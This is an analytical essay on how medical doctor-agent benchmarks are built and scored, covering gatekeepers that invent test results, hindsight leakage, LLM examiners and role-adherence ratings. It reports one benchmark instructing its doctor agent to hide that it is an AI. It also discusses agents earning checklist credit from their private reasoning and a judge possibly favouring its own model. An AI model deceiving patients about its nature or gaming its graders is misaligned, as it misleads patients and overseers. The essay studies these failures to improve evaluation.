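*KlinikeBench* supplies results in several ways. A language model wrote its stored results in advance, and its developers checked them for explicit mentions of the diagnosis. Writing results in advance lets a clinician read all of them before any doctor agent does. A missing laboratory result may come back as not available, while another route returns a result marked as mocked. Missing vital signs get fixed fallback values, so two patients with different illnesses could have the same pulse.

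### A gatekeeper that knows the diagnosis

Nori and colleagues chose to let the examiner make up test results. Their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into consultations. The doctor, who may be a person or a model, starts with a summary of two or three sentences.

The gatekeeper runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and has the full case file, including the diagnosis. Physicians wrote its rules, which allow it to disclose only what a clinician could learn from the question asked or the test ordered. It withholds scans until the doctor orders them, and the doctor must order the exact confirmatory test to get a finding that proves the disease. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper writes one that fits the rest of the case and gives it to the doctor without marking it as synthetic.

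A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, both real and synthetic. They looked for clues to the diagnosis, results of tests nobody had ordered, interpretation, and decisive findings released too early. They flagged eight as possible problems but decided, after discussion, that none had leaked the diagnosis.

That is a good result, but it is a rate per response. With no leaks in 508 responses, the true rate could still be about 0.75 per cent. The physicians who took the test made about 14 requests per case, so at that rate one consultation in ten would contain a leak. The reviewers were also looking for responses that seemed improper, and a synthetic result that fits the disease a little too well would not seem improper to them.

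Nori and colleagues published one full transcript, with each answer marked as real or synthetic. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her kidneys, heart and aorta. Of the 21 answers the doctor received, 12 were synthetic answers generated by the gatekeeper, including three of the six test results.

The doctor, a system called MAI-DxO, first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and ordered the blood test for it. The file had no result for that test, so the gatekeeper generated a normal one. The doctor then moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of immune cells called histiocytes, to the top of its list and ordered a biopsy, leg X-rays and a mutation test. The gatekeeper also generated the biopsy and X-ray results, both typical of the disease. The mutation result was real, and the diagnosis was correct.

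The doctor might well have succeeded without the synthetic results, because the real result described histiocytes with the mutation. But it ordered that test only after a synthetic blood value, written by a gatekeeper that already had the diagnosis, turned it away from its first idea.

It is unclear whether the gatekeeper followed the rule on scans in the same transcript. The doctor asked whether the patient had had any scans in the past few months and what they had found, and the gatekeeper replied with the findings of two CT examinations and an MRI. This is arguably a fair answer about past scans, but the doctor got all three results without ordering any scans, in a benchmark that charges for tests and counts a run of questions as one $300 visit.

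### Testing for hindsight

Nori and colleagues write that their gatekeeper removes hindsight from the original case write-ups. The November 2026 study *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* tested whether simulators of this kind put it back. The researchers call their method HINDAUDIT and applied it to 27,489 emergency admissions at one American hospital. They sorted the admissions into 50 groups of diagnoses and separated three channels through which hindsight could reach a doctor agent:

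- the line in the simulator's prompt that states the final diagnosis;
- the rest of the patient's history in that prompt, which a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known;
- the case text that the doctor agent reads at the start.

For the first two channels, they varied what the simulator was told. One version had the history H and the diagnosis D, a second had only H, and a third had only the patient's sex and main complaint, P:

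S⁺ = (H, D), S⁻ = H, S⁰ = P.

The difference between S⁺ and S⁻ isolates the effect of the diagnosis line, and the difference between S⁻ and S⁰ isolates the effect of the history.

To detect leaks, the researchers trained statistical classifiers to predict the diagnosis group from laboratory results, using only real patients' data. They then ran the classifiers on simulated results for 460 test cases. If a simulator's knowledge of the diagnosis had influenced the results it produced, the classifiers should have identified the right group more often.

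Adding the diagnosis line raised accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points across five simulators in seven configurations. The largest gain came from a small model that the researchers had trained, and the effect on ordinary models with a gatekeeper's prompt was too small to measure. Even with the diagnosis in the prompt, simulated results were less informative than real ones.

The simulators may still have used what they knew. Deleting the diagnosis line removes little information when the history also reveals the diagnosis. About half of the histories contained a word for the diagnosis. A simple text classifier found the right group from the history alone in 56 per cent of cases, while a classifier that saw all the real examination results did so in 40 per cent. When the researchers removed the history too, simulated results became slightly less informative for every simulator they tested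 this way.

### Signal retention and typicalization

The researchers also measured how much diagnostic information survives when a simulator replaces the laboratory. Let p_real be the average probability that the classifier gives to the true diagnosis when it sees real results, p_sim the same average for simulated results, and c the probability from pure chance, which is 1/50 with 50 groups. Then

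signal retention = (p_sim − c) / (p_real − c).

A value of 1 means that simulated results are as informative as real ones, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. For eight groups of diseases that blood and urine tests usually establish, one gatekeeper had p_sim = 0.110 and p_real = 0.264. Its retention was

(0.110 − 0.02) / (0.264 − 0.02) = 0.090 / 0.244 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 per cent. Dividing 0.110 by 0.264 without subtracting chance would give 42 per cent and flatter the simulator.

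Across all 50 groups, retention depended strongly on the kind of simulator. The table gives results for simulators that were given the history and diagnosis and generated each result without access to the others. One column is for a simple linear classifier and the other is for a more flexible one.

| Simulator | Retention, linear classifier | Retention, flexible classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B with a gatekeeper prompt | 16% | 43% |
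| Phi-4 with a gatekeeper prompt | 20% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with a gatekeeper prompt | 32% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 72B with a gatekeeper prompt | 27% | 62% |
| DiagGym, trained on hospital records | 72% | 76% |

DiagGym's simulator has only 7 billion parameters, but it learned from real records which values occur together, and it kept much more of the signal than a prompted model ten times its size. This ordering matters more than the exact percentages, which change a lot with the classifier.

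Prompted simulators lose information partly because they make patients too typical. Most people with a serious blood infection have an abnormal white-cell count, but some have a normal one, and a simulator may report an abnormal count for them too. The researchers call this typicalization. They count a normal real result as atypical if at least 60 per cent of patients with that diagnosis have an abnormal one, then measure how often the simulator changes it to abnormal. They also measure how often it changes an abnormal result to normal when at most 20 per cent of such patients have an abnormal one.

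The 32B gatekeeper changed 61 per cent of the atypically normal results when given the history and diagnosis, and 39 per cent when given only the patient's sex and complaint. It therefore makes some results more typical even without knowing the diagnosis, because a language model writes what is usual.

A results examiner that makes cases more typical may be following its instructions. Tan and colleagues tell theirs to write the "most CONSISTENT" result, which is practically an instruction to typicalize. Such an examiner would pass an audit of role adherence, although its patients' conditions are easier to recognise than those of real patients.

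### Could simulated results still raise scores?

Low retention suggests that a gatekeeper makes diagnosis harder. The researchers found signs that it can also make it easier.

The planned test couldn't show whether simulating laboratory results affects diagnosis, because the 14B doctor agent made so little use of any results. It diagnosed 20.7 per cent of cases correctly with real results, 19.3 per cent with simulated ones and 19.6 per cent with none.

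They then tested a stronger 32B agent, which did benefit from results, on 175 cases from the eight groups usually diagnosed by laboratory tests. When the gatekeeper had the history and diagnosis, the agent's accuracy was 4.0 points higher than when the gatekeeper had only the sex and complaint, and the agent's top five included the true diagnosis 8.0 points more often than when the agent received the patient's real results.

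So the same results were less informative for the classifier but more useful to the agent. The researchers suggest typicalization as the reason. An agent may look for two or three decisive values, and the gatekeeper makes those values match the textbook. The classifier uses up to 300 different tests, so it performs worse when the other results lose detail. Interpretive wording is an unlikely explanation because it appeared in only 0.4 per cent of the results.

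This finding is tentative. The researchers chose the subset after the main test had failed and did not correct for the many comparisons they made. They also did not run the version that would separate the diagnosis line from the history. The top-one advantage over real results was only 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The whole simulator audit also covered only laboratory panels, and it used open models that the researchers could run on their own server. A stronger gatekeeper such as o4-mini might lose less of the signal. Scans and biopsies are a bigger gap, because the examiner reports them in prose and can choose words that point to the disease. Nobody has audited results like the made-up biopsy in the Erdheim-Chester case in this way.

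### Hindsight before the consultation starts

The largest effect came from the third channel, the case text. Benchmark builders often ask a language model to summarise a discharge record as if the patient had just arrived. The researchers produced such summaries with DiagGym's published instructions and its filter, which rejects summaries that state the diagnosis. They compared these with a reconstruction of what the hospital had on file when the patient arrived: the nurse's triage record, allergies, past illnesses and family history.

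Four language models then chose the most likely of the 50 groups for each of 1,053 patients. In a separate run, six interactive agents read the same texts and could order up to eight examinations, for which they received real results.

| Text about the patient | Four models, no examinations | Six interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from arrival | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 37.9% |
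| History from the discharge record | 45.3% | 43.2% |

Rewriting the case text thus raised accuracy by 14 points with no change to the models. The researchers preregistered a repeat of the four-model comparison on other patients, and the gap there was 11 points. Deleting every word for the diagnosis didn't shrink that gap. Details such as the bus driver's swollen calf and long flight can suggest a clot without naming it.

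The 14-point gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because some of it must come from ordinary history-taking that the triage record leaves out. A doctor at the bedside could have asked about the calf and the flight, but the hospital's data don't include the emergency doctor's notes, which would show who asked what.

The agents' ranking changed much less than their scores. Among the six agents, only one of the 15 possible pairs swapped order between the summary and the arrival record, which gives a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of (14 − 1)/15 ≈ 0.87. A benchmark built from discharge summaries may therefore still show which model is better while exaggerating how good all of them are.

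The opening text can make the case easier even if every agent keeps to its role, with the patient waiting for every question and the results examiner returning only what was ordered. An audit that starts with the first turn of dialogue will miss this.

### Keeping to the mark sheet

The scoring examiner has three main rules: mark what is on the sheet, don't help the candidate, and give no credit for anything the candidate didn't say or do.

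Yao and colleagues turned the mark sheets of the American clinical skills exam into instructions for an LLM examiner. Their benchmark, MedQA-CS, has 1,667 items in four sections, each with its own criteria.

In the history section, the examiner scores each of the doctor's questions 0 or 1. A question scores 1 only if it matches one in a prepared bank and doesn't repeat an earlier one. For the physical examination, the examiner checks whether the doctor chose the right examinations and gave sound reasons, and deducts marks for unnecessary ones. The "closure" section covers the end of the visit, when the doctor explains the likely causes, sets out a plan and answers a hard question such as "Am I going to die?" It also has criteria for plain language and compassion. In the last section, each proposed diagnosis earns points for its name and for the findings that support it. The examiner records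 its reasoning with each score, so a person can check why it gave that mark.

An examiner that keeps to the sheet sometimes has to mark down a good doctor. Suppose the question bank for the bus driver's case has no question about bodybuilding, and a doctor asks whether the driver takes anything to build muscle. The question would uncover his testosterone use, but the examiner must give it 0. An examiner that awards the mark anyway may have better medical judgement, but its scores can no longer be compared between candidates. The remedy is to correct the bank and mark everyone again.

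Yao and colleagues had three experts mark GPT-4's answers with the same instructions, then compared the LLM examiners' marks with the experts' average. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

| Section | Between pairs of experts | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.77 to 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.25 |
| Physical examination | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
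| Closure | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 | −0.05 |

Current models would probably do better than these older ones, but the contrast between sections is more likely to last. GPT-4 did well where the sheet has definite answers. Matching questions to a bank needs so little judgement that BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, reached 0.86 on the history section.

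Yao and colleagues say the figure for closure is low because the criteria are subjective. That can't be the whole explanation, because the experts agreed with one another about as well on closure as on history, so they evidently shared a standard that GPT-4 did not use. The sample was also small. If the figure of 0.47 comes from ten cases, which seems to be the number the experts marked, its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.23 to 0.85.

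The French OSCE study found a similar divide. Across 67 recorded dialogues, agreement between GPT-4o-mini and human markers was only 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.85 on stations where the candidate talked to a patient and had no documents to analyse. The human raters barely agreed with one another on naturalness, fluency and coherence, so their ratings could not serve as a standard for judging the model's.

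An examiner that follows its scoring sheet also reproduces the sheet's faults. In ClinDEF, the examiner can give up to 10 marks for admitting uncertainty, giving a plan to check the diagnosis and explaining the risks to the patient. But the doctor agent's instructions require it to finish with "a single, specific disease name", which ends the consultation. No model averaged more than 4 out of 10 on this part of the rubric. Tang and colleagues interpret these low scores as overconfidence, which may be partly right, but the doctor agents had little opportunity to score higher without breaking their own role.

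### Coaching the candidate

The simplest way to prevent coaching is to keep the scoring examiner out of the conversation. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) does this in its examination condition. The evaluator scores the encounter afterwards, in the background, using a weighted checklist that covers history, examination, diagnosis and plan.

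An examiner that can speak during the consultation may unintentionally coach the candidate. In the Erdheim-Chester transcript, MAI-DxO asks itself, "Are you quite sure about your diagnosis?" before settling on an answer. That is harmless because MAI-DxO doesn't have access to the correct answer. If a scoring examiner asked the same question only after wrong diagnoses, every candidate would soon learn to change its answer on hearing it.

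### Credit for things that never happened

High correlation with experts doesn't show whether an examiner marks too generously. If an LLM examiner gave every doctor 15 marks more than the experts did, the correlation would still be 1. Giving credit for questions the doctor never asked tends to raise scores in this way, so the correlations for MedQA-CS can't show how often the examiner did it.

In the benchmark by Nori and colleagues, physicians and the LLM judge both marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed on five. In four of the five, the physicians thought the judge had wrongly rejected a correct answer. The judge seems to err towards strictness, although five disagreements are too few to be sure.

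Human examiners often make this mistake. In *Quality Action Assurance*, Rogers, Shiels and colleagues (2026) asked four clinicians each to mark 30 medical students who were treating a sick child in virtual reality. The clinicians described aloud what they saw. The students acted through menus, so the software logged every action. The researchers could then compare the clinicians' statements with the log.

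Of the 120 assessments, 73 contained at least one factual error, with 104 errors in total. Half described actions that never took place, and half attributed real actions to the wrong person, such as crediting the child with something the carer had said. One examiner announced that a student had requested a lumbar puncture and later marked the student down for it, though the log contained no such request.

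The four clinicians nevertheless agreed well on the marks, with coefficients of about 0.65 to 0.86. Agreement between markers, human or artificial, is weak evidence that the marks are based on fact, because several people watching the same performance can expect the same next step and all believe they saw it, even if it didn't happen.

About half of the errors changed a grade, usually by raising it. Correcting them changed the overall scores of 23 of the 30 students, lowering 20 of them. It also lowered the pass mark, which depends on the whole group's results, and one student who had failed would have passed. The study covered one scenario with four examiners, and a single researcher labelled the errors, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere.

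Rogers and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 compare each examiner's statements with a record of the student's actions. The model found 77 per cent of the errors, and 70 per cent of its warnings were correct. When they searched for keywords instead, under 3 per cent of the warnings were correct, because an examiner who mentions an action may be saying that the student left it out.

The check should be easier in a simulated consultation, where the transcript is a complete record of what the doctor said and ordered. The test could require the examiner to quote the line that earns each mark, and a short program could confirm that the doctor wrote it. The program would also need to separate the lines the patient received from the doctor agent's reasoning, which many agents write out before they act. Otherwise, a doctor agent could earn the mark for asking about allergies by writing "check for contrast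 allergy first" in its reasoning. It could then order the bus driver's scan without asking him, and he would get the dye that once gave him hives.

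## Doctors that skip required steps or leave their role

A doctor agent can skip a required step while staying in its role. It might order the bus driver's scan without asking about allergies, yet sound like a doctor throughout. An agent can also complete the required steps and still leave its role, for example by asking every question on the mark sheet and then telling the driver that, as an AI, it can't diagnose anyone.

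Skipped steps and departures from the role need different tests. A reader can point to the line where a doctor leaves its role, but can notice a skipped step only by knowing which steps were required.

### Leaving the role

A doctor agent can leave its role by speaking as an AI or by answering for the patient, for example by writing "and you have no allergies" before the patient has said anything about allergies. It can also give advice that its role forbids, or claim to do something impossible in the setting, such as listening to the patient's chest in a text chat.

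Whether an act counts as a lapse depends on the simulated setting. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which builds its consultations from hospital records, the instructions place the doctor face to face with the patient in an outpatient clinic, so offering to shake hands is appropriate. The scoring prompt in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* treats the consultation as remote and lists shaking hands as an act to penalize.

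The doctor in *AIPatient Arena* must also hide from the patient that it is an AI. This rule is harmless when the patient is another program, but a doctor agent that followed it in a real clinic would be deceiving patients.

Some designers prevent certain lapses by limiting what the doctor can do. *MedEvoEval* (2026), which studies whether doctor agents improve over a series of simulated cases, allows only four actions: asking a question, requesting a test, calling in a consultant and giving the final answer. The doctor must pick each test from a fixed catalogue, may ask at most two questions at a time and must finish with exactly one diagnosis. A short program can check all these limits, but it can't as easily check the rule against inventing information, because the doctor could slip an invented finding into the wording of a question.

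*DischargeBench* (2026) tests models that prepare patients to leave hospital, and uses a language model as a judge to check each turn for lapses. The judge receives the speaker's full instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, then returns a pass, a warning or a fail with a label such as "role drift" or "hallucination". Checking each turn suits departures from the role, which happen in a particular message. Most of the labels describe faults in what the agent wrote, but one, for ending the conversation too early, could catch a doctor that stops before finishing its work.

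### Skipping a step

A doctor agent breaks its role if it skips a step in its instructions, such as asking about allergies. If that step is only on the mark sheet, the agent has done the job badly but hasn't disobeyed its instructions. Students in an OSCE don't see the mark sheet either, but they have learned in training what examiners expect.

An examiner needs to describe the step precisely enough to tell whether the doctor did it. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) gives a language model rules for describing doctors' mistakes. For an omission, the model must write "Did not" followed by the specific action. For a wrong action, it must state what the doctor did and what the doctor should have done instead. For a timing error, it must state what the doctor delayed. It must also replace words such as "adequate" with specific questions, so "took an inadequate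 history" might become "did not ask about allergies before ordering a contrast scan".

Doctors can also move on too soon. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested models that guided people through cleaning a practice wound. The models sometimes announced the next step before the person had finished the current one, even when explicitly told not to. Six of the models did this more often when given the complete procedure. When one participant asked whether to throw away the gauze, Claude 3.5 Sonnet just said yes. With the procedure in its prompt, it said yes and added that the person could now wash the wound.

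These models are old, but the finding suggests a risk in giving a doctor agent the full list of steps to prevent omissions. The agent may complete more steps but rush through them.

### Four scores for one consultation

Researchers score doctors' conduct with a general rating, a checklist, a check on the order of steps or a count of turns. Each method can miss a failure that another catches. Suppose the mark sheet for the bus driver has six items: when the breathlessness began, leg swelling, recent travel, medicines, allergies and a CT scan. The doctor must also ask about allergies before the scan. The table shows how three invented doctors who all diagnose the clot would score.

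| Score | Skips medicines and allergies | Asks everything but claims to listen to his chest | Asks about allergies after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rating of role adherence | High | Low | High |
| Checklist | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Order of steps | No violation, unless a missing step counts as one | No violation | One violation |
| Turns | 5 | 7 | 7 |

A checklist can give partial credit. In *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), a doctor earns 1 for completing an item, 0.5 for addressing it incompletely or indirectly, and 0 for leaving it out. The half mark is useful for a question such as "Any medical problems I should know about?", which might reveal an allergy but doesn't ask about allergies directly. It also gives two judges more ways to disagree on a score.

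To check the order of steps, someone has to decide what the right order is. *MedConsultBench* derives it from 35,792 real online consultations. Its developers grouped the doctors' questions into 100 types and looked at every pair. If type A came before type B in at least 80 per cent of the consultations that contained both, they made this a rule. If P is the set of rules for a case and V the set that the doctor breaks, the score is

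violation rate = |V| / |P|,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A doctor that breaks two of ten rules scores 0.2, and lower is better.

The 80 per cent threshold reflects what doctors usually do, which isn't always what safety requires. Asking about onset before severity is mostly a habit, while asking about allergies before giving contrast dye can prevent harm. The formula also compares the positions of two questions, so it doesn't apply when the doctor skips one of them. Unless the benchmark counts missing questions separately, a doctor can lower its violation rate by asking fewer questions.

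*MedConsultBench* does have a separate measure for missing information. For each diagnosis, it lists up to 12 facts that doctors typically use to support it or rule it out. If the doctor makes its diagnosis at turn T_dx and the limit is T_max, its score is

(necessary facts obtained / necessary facts) × (T_max / T_dx).

The second factor rewards speed heavily. A doctor that obtains half of the necessary facts in four turns scores the same as one that obtains all of them in eight, even though the measure is meant to penalize premature diagnosis. Reporting only the first factor would avoid this.

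Counting turns is the simplest of the four methods and the least informative. *MedConsultBench* criticizes it as a measure of consultation quality, since a doctor can spend many turns on aimless questions and still reach the right diagnosis. Among the 19 models tested, many correct diagnoses followed incomplete or badly ordered questioning.

### A doctor with a quarter of the script

An experiment by the French OSCE researchers shows how far a general rating and a checklist can diverge. The researchers recorded 240 practice consultations in which 99 sixth-year medical students took turns as candidates. Students also played the patients and examiners. The researchers then used language models to generate 792 more consultations for 11 of the exam stations.

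Each station has a sheet for the doctor with the context and aims of the visit, a sheet for the patient and a mark sheet for the examiner. In the generated consultations, the doctor agent received its own sheet and, as a script, the items on the mark sheet, up to four at a time. Its checklist score therefore measures how well it followed the script and is weak evidence of its clinical skill. The script was useful for this experiment because the researchers could make the doctor skip steps by shortening it.

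Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the doctor and the patient. The researchers gave the doctor all, half or a quarter of the criteria, and also disturbed the shortened scripts. GPT-4o-mini then judged the dialogues, using one prompt to tick off the items on the mark sheet and another to rate the doctor's role adherence from 1 to 5. Each average covers 44 dialogues.

| Doctor | Checklist score | Role-adherence rating | Rating rescaled to run from 0 to 100 |
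|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with 100% of the criteria | 87.5% | 4.76 | 94 |
| Agent with 50% | 46.2% | 4.31 | 83 |
| Agent with 25% | 25.7% | 3.89 | 72 |
| Recorded students | 68.6% | 4.03 | 76 |

The checklist score fell by 62 points between the full script and the shortest one, while the rescaled rating fell by 22. A doctor that did about a quarter of what the station required still received a rating of 3.89, close to the 4 that the judge's scale defines as "consistently in role with only minor issues".

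The agent with half the criteria received a higher rating for role adherence than the students, although it completed 46 per cent of the mark sheet and they completed 69 per cent. The students' rating may have been unfairly low, because they sat in a room with the patient, while the judge's prompt specified a remote consultation and a penalty for physical examinations. The judge may also give higher ratings to the tidy sentences of a language model than to transcribed speech.

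The full script did not produce a perfect checklist score, possibly because the doctor's instructions could conflict. The doctor had to ask one question at a time and cover every item in the current batch, but a batch could contain four items and last only three turns. A doctor that asked one question per turn might have had no turn left for the fourth item.

### Why the rating missed the omissions

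The judge for the role rating saw the doctor's sheet and the dialogue but not the mark sheet. The only criteria in its prompt were clinical context, communication style and what a spoken consultation allows. A doctor that greets the bus driver, asks two sensible questions and says goodbye does nothing wrong by these criteria. To mark it down, the judge would have to work out the missing questions from its medical knowledge, and the prompt contained no instruction to do so.

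The rating fell somewhat. The doctor's sheet includes the aims of the consultation, so a judge could notice if a doctor ignored one.

Small differences in the rating probably mean little. The researchers also ran the experiment with two additions to the patient, a correction loop and a search of the patient's sheet. With half the criteria in its script each time, the doctor was rated from 4.14 to 4.55 across the three set-ups. That range is nearly as wide as the drop in rating from halving the script. GPT-4o-mini judged each dialogue only once, so nobody knows how much its ratings of the same dialogue would vary.

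The checklist scores depend on the same judge, but the researchers did compare those scores with human marks. On the recorded dialogues, agreement (the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC) was 0.41 overall and 0.85 at patient-only stations without documents. Overall agreement was probably lower partly because transcripts leave out the X-ray or test report the candidate is discussing. The higher figure is more relevant to the experiment because the generated consultations excluded stations with such documents. However, the examiners in the recorded sessions were students, so the comparison may show only that the judge agrees with other students.

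Nobody compared the role ratings with human ratings. The experiment shows that the rating changes little when steps are missing, as one might expect from its wording. It doesn't show whether the rating detects doctors that leave their role, which is its purpose. A similar experiment could test this by keeping the full script but having the doctor say in some dialogues that it is an AI, or claim to be listening to the patient's chest.

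### What MAQuE forbids

*The Dialogue That Heals* measures role adherence with stricter rules. Its benchmark, MAQuE, tests only how doctor agents ask questions. The agent interviews a simulated patient for up to ten rounds, and GPT-5 then reads the dialogue and makes the diagnosis.

GPT-4o-mini reads the doctor's questions as a series and gives them one adherence score from 1 to 5, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The doctor must always act as a professional doctor and must only ask questions. It may not

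- reveal that it is an AI, add disclaimers or comment on the conversation itself;
- list several unrelated questions in one turn;
- give a diagnosis, medical reasoning, treatment advice or conclusions.

Repeating a question doesn't count against adherence, because MAQuE has a separate score for coherence.

MAQuE's ban on medical reasoning would rule out some good interviewing. A doctor that tells the bus driver, "I'm asking about travel because long flights can cause clots," loses marks, even though the explanation might persuade him to answer. The withholding patients in MedDialBench revealed certain facts only after the doctor had explained why they mattered, so a doctor that followed MAQuE's rules could never get those facts.

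The doctor's instructions are also shorter than the judge's rules. They tell the doctor to ask one question per turn and never to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. They don't mention disclaimers or medical reasoning, so a doctor can lose marks for breaking a rule it never received.

| Doctor agent | Adherence | Questions asked | Patient facts obtained | Correct diagnoses by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
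| GPT-5-Chat | 0.99 | 8.7 | 30.2% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 | 5.1 | 22.6% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 6.7 | 28.8% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 9.7 | 38.5% | 66.2% |
| UltraMedical | 0.35 | 10.0 | 22.5% | 54.0% |

High adherence was again a poor indicator of whether the doctor had done its work. DeepSeek-V3 followed the rules almost perfectly but obtained under a quarter of the facts. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained the most facts of any model tested but had the lowest adherence of the leading commercial models. UltraMedical, a specialized medical model, had the lowest adherence overall and also obtained few facts.

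Attempts to improve the questioning had mixed effects. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to collect the patient's personal details, symptoms, history and examination results before finishing, its adherence rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but its coverage of the facts fell from 39.5 to 35.0 per cent. When they had it reason step by step before each question, adherence dropped to 0.77, which they suggest was due to overthinking. Some of its reasoning may also have ended up in its messages to the patient, which would break the rule against medical reasoning.

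Seven people without medical training compared pairs of conversations from a sample of 208, and their judgements of adherence correlated with the automatic scores at 0.92. The sample came from four models. Three had adherence scores above 0.95 and the fourth, UltraMedical, scored much lower, so a judge could reach a high correlation largely by separating UltraMedical from the rest. The correlation is weaker evidence that the judge can rank doctors that mostly behave well.

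### When a short consultation is a lapse

ClinDEF's rubric for history completeness has six areas: the present illness, past illnesses, medicines, allergies, family history and social circumstances. A doctor that covers one area scores 2 out of 10, two areas 4 and three areas 6. No doctor averaged above 3.8, which corresponds to about two areas.

Qwen2.5-7B, the least accurate of the 15 models, got that best score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, scored 2.6 for its history. Across all 15 models, accuracy and history completeness had a correlation of about −0.1, so models that took fuller histories did not tend to diagnose better. The models scored somewhat higher for exploring the main complaint, but the best score, from Claude Sonnet 4, was only 6.3 out of 10.

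Tang and colleagues call this a deficiency in a basic clinical skill. That seems partly right, but the doctor's instructions are to rule out similar diseases and reach a diagnosis, with no mention of the six areas. A doctor that skips family history to order a decisive test is following those instructions.

Short consultations also limit the score. DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed after about four turns on average (Tang and colleagues report 3.86 in their table and 4.41 in their text). If one of those turns is a test and the last is the diagnosis, only two remain for questions, which is too few to cover most of the six areas. The doctor could have continued, since the limit was 15 turns.

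It is hard to tell from the turn count whether DeepSeek-R1 stopped too early. It took about four turns and was right in 63.4 per cent of cases, while GPT-4o took more than five and was right in 63.1 per cent, so DeepSeek-R1 looks efficient on accuracy alone. Qwen3-8B also took about four turns but was right in only 51 per cent of cases. It may have asked too little, or it may have had enough information and drawn the wrong conclusion.

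MAQuE can separate these explanations because GPT-5 makes every diagnosis, so any difference between doctors must come from what their questions brought out. GPT-5 was right in 40 per cent of cases when it saw only the patient's opening complaint and in 85 per cent when it saw the full record. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked three fewer questions than Claude Sonnet 4, yet GPT-5 diagnosed slightly more cases correctly from its dialogues, so Gemini's shorter consultations were efficient. DeepSeek-V3 asked only about five questions and probably stopped too soon, since GPT-5 was right 12 percentage points less often with its dialogues than with Gemini's.

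Even this comparison misses steps that protect the patient without helping the diagnosis. The bus driver's reaction to contrast dye doesn't make a clot more or less likely. A doctor could skip the allergy question in every case and lose no diagnostic accuracy, while a doctor that asked it would look slower. An omission can be a lapse either because the answer could have changed the diagnosis or because it could have changed what was safe to do. Comparing diagnoses can detect only the first kind. Someone has to list the step on the mark sheet to detect the second.

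Some doctor agents diagnose early because they were instructed to. *AIPatient Arena* requires its doctor to give a diagnosis and treatment plan at turn 15 even if it lacks information. Scorers should count a guess at that point separately from one the doctor chooses to make at turn four.

### A doctor barred from giving advice

In most of these simulations, the doctor has to reach a diagnosis. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a doctor agent that was forbidden to tell the patient its diagnosis. The agent, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), is a version of AMIE, Google's system for diagnostic conversations. It takes the patient's history, writes notes and drafts a message to the patient. A physician then reviews the notes and decides whether to send the message. A second agent screens each of g-AMIE's replies for forbidden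 advice before the patient sees it.

The rule bars individualized medical advice, meaning either a diagnosis based on the person's symptoms, history or results, or a recommendation tailored to that person, including treatments, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes. The doctor may not tell the bus driver that he could have a clot or that he should go straight to hospital, so keeping to a role isn't always safe. Physicians who had reviewed g-AMIE's work asked for more ways to respond, including calling an ambulance.

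Trained actors played each of the study's 60 scenarios three times by text: once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had only a few years of experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three groups had to follow the same rule. The actors were scripted to ask questions, including about their diagnosis, which regularly put pressure on all three groups to break the rule.

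Afterwards, an independent physician read each consultation and rated whether it contained individualized advice, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely".

| Group | Consultations without individualized advice | Consultations that definitely contained it |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% | 0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 5% |
| Primary care physicians | 71.7% | 15% |

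The first two figures differ by one consultation out of 60. g-AMIE complied in 54, which gives its rate a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 80 to 95 per cent. The physicians did clearly worse. Vedadi and colleagues note that physicians are used to giving advice and that nobody had trained the participants to work under this rule, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they would follow it with practice.

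Some cases were hard to classify. In one, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could be read as mild advice or as an ordinary request for information. In another consultation, a physician wrote that they would order blood tests and that the patient should have them soon. That clearly broke the rule, although doctors in ClinDEF are supposed to order tests.

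Only one physician rated each consultation for advice, so the study can't show how often a second would have disagreed. In an earlier exercise, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE dialogues and agreed 80 per cent of the time, which suggests that disagreements would be fairly common. An automatic rater also scored the study's consultations and favoured g-AMIE more strongly than the physicians did. Both the rater and g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so self-preference could partly explain this.

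A doctor could avoid giving advice by hardly speaking, so Vedadi and colleagues measured how much of the history each group took. Each scenario had ten "red flag" symptoms that exam designers considered important to ask about. G-AMIE covered 64.2 per cent of them on average, compared with 40.0 and 51.7 per cent for the two human groups, so it had not kept the rule against giving advice by asking less.

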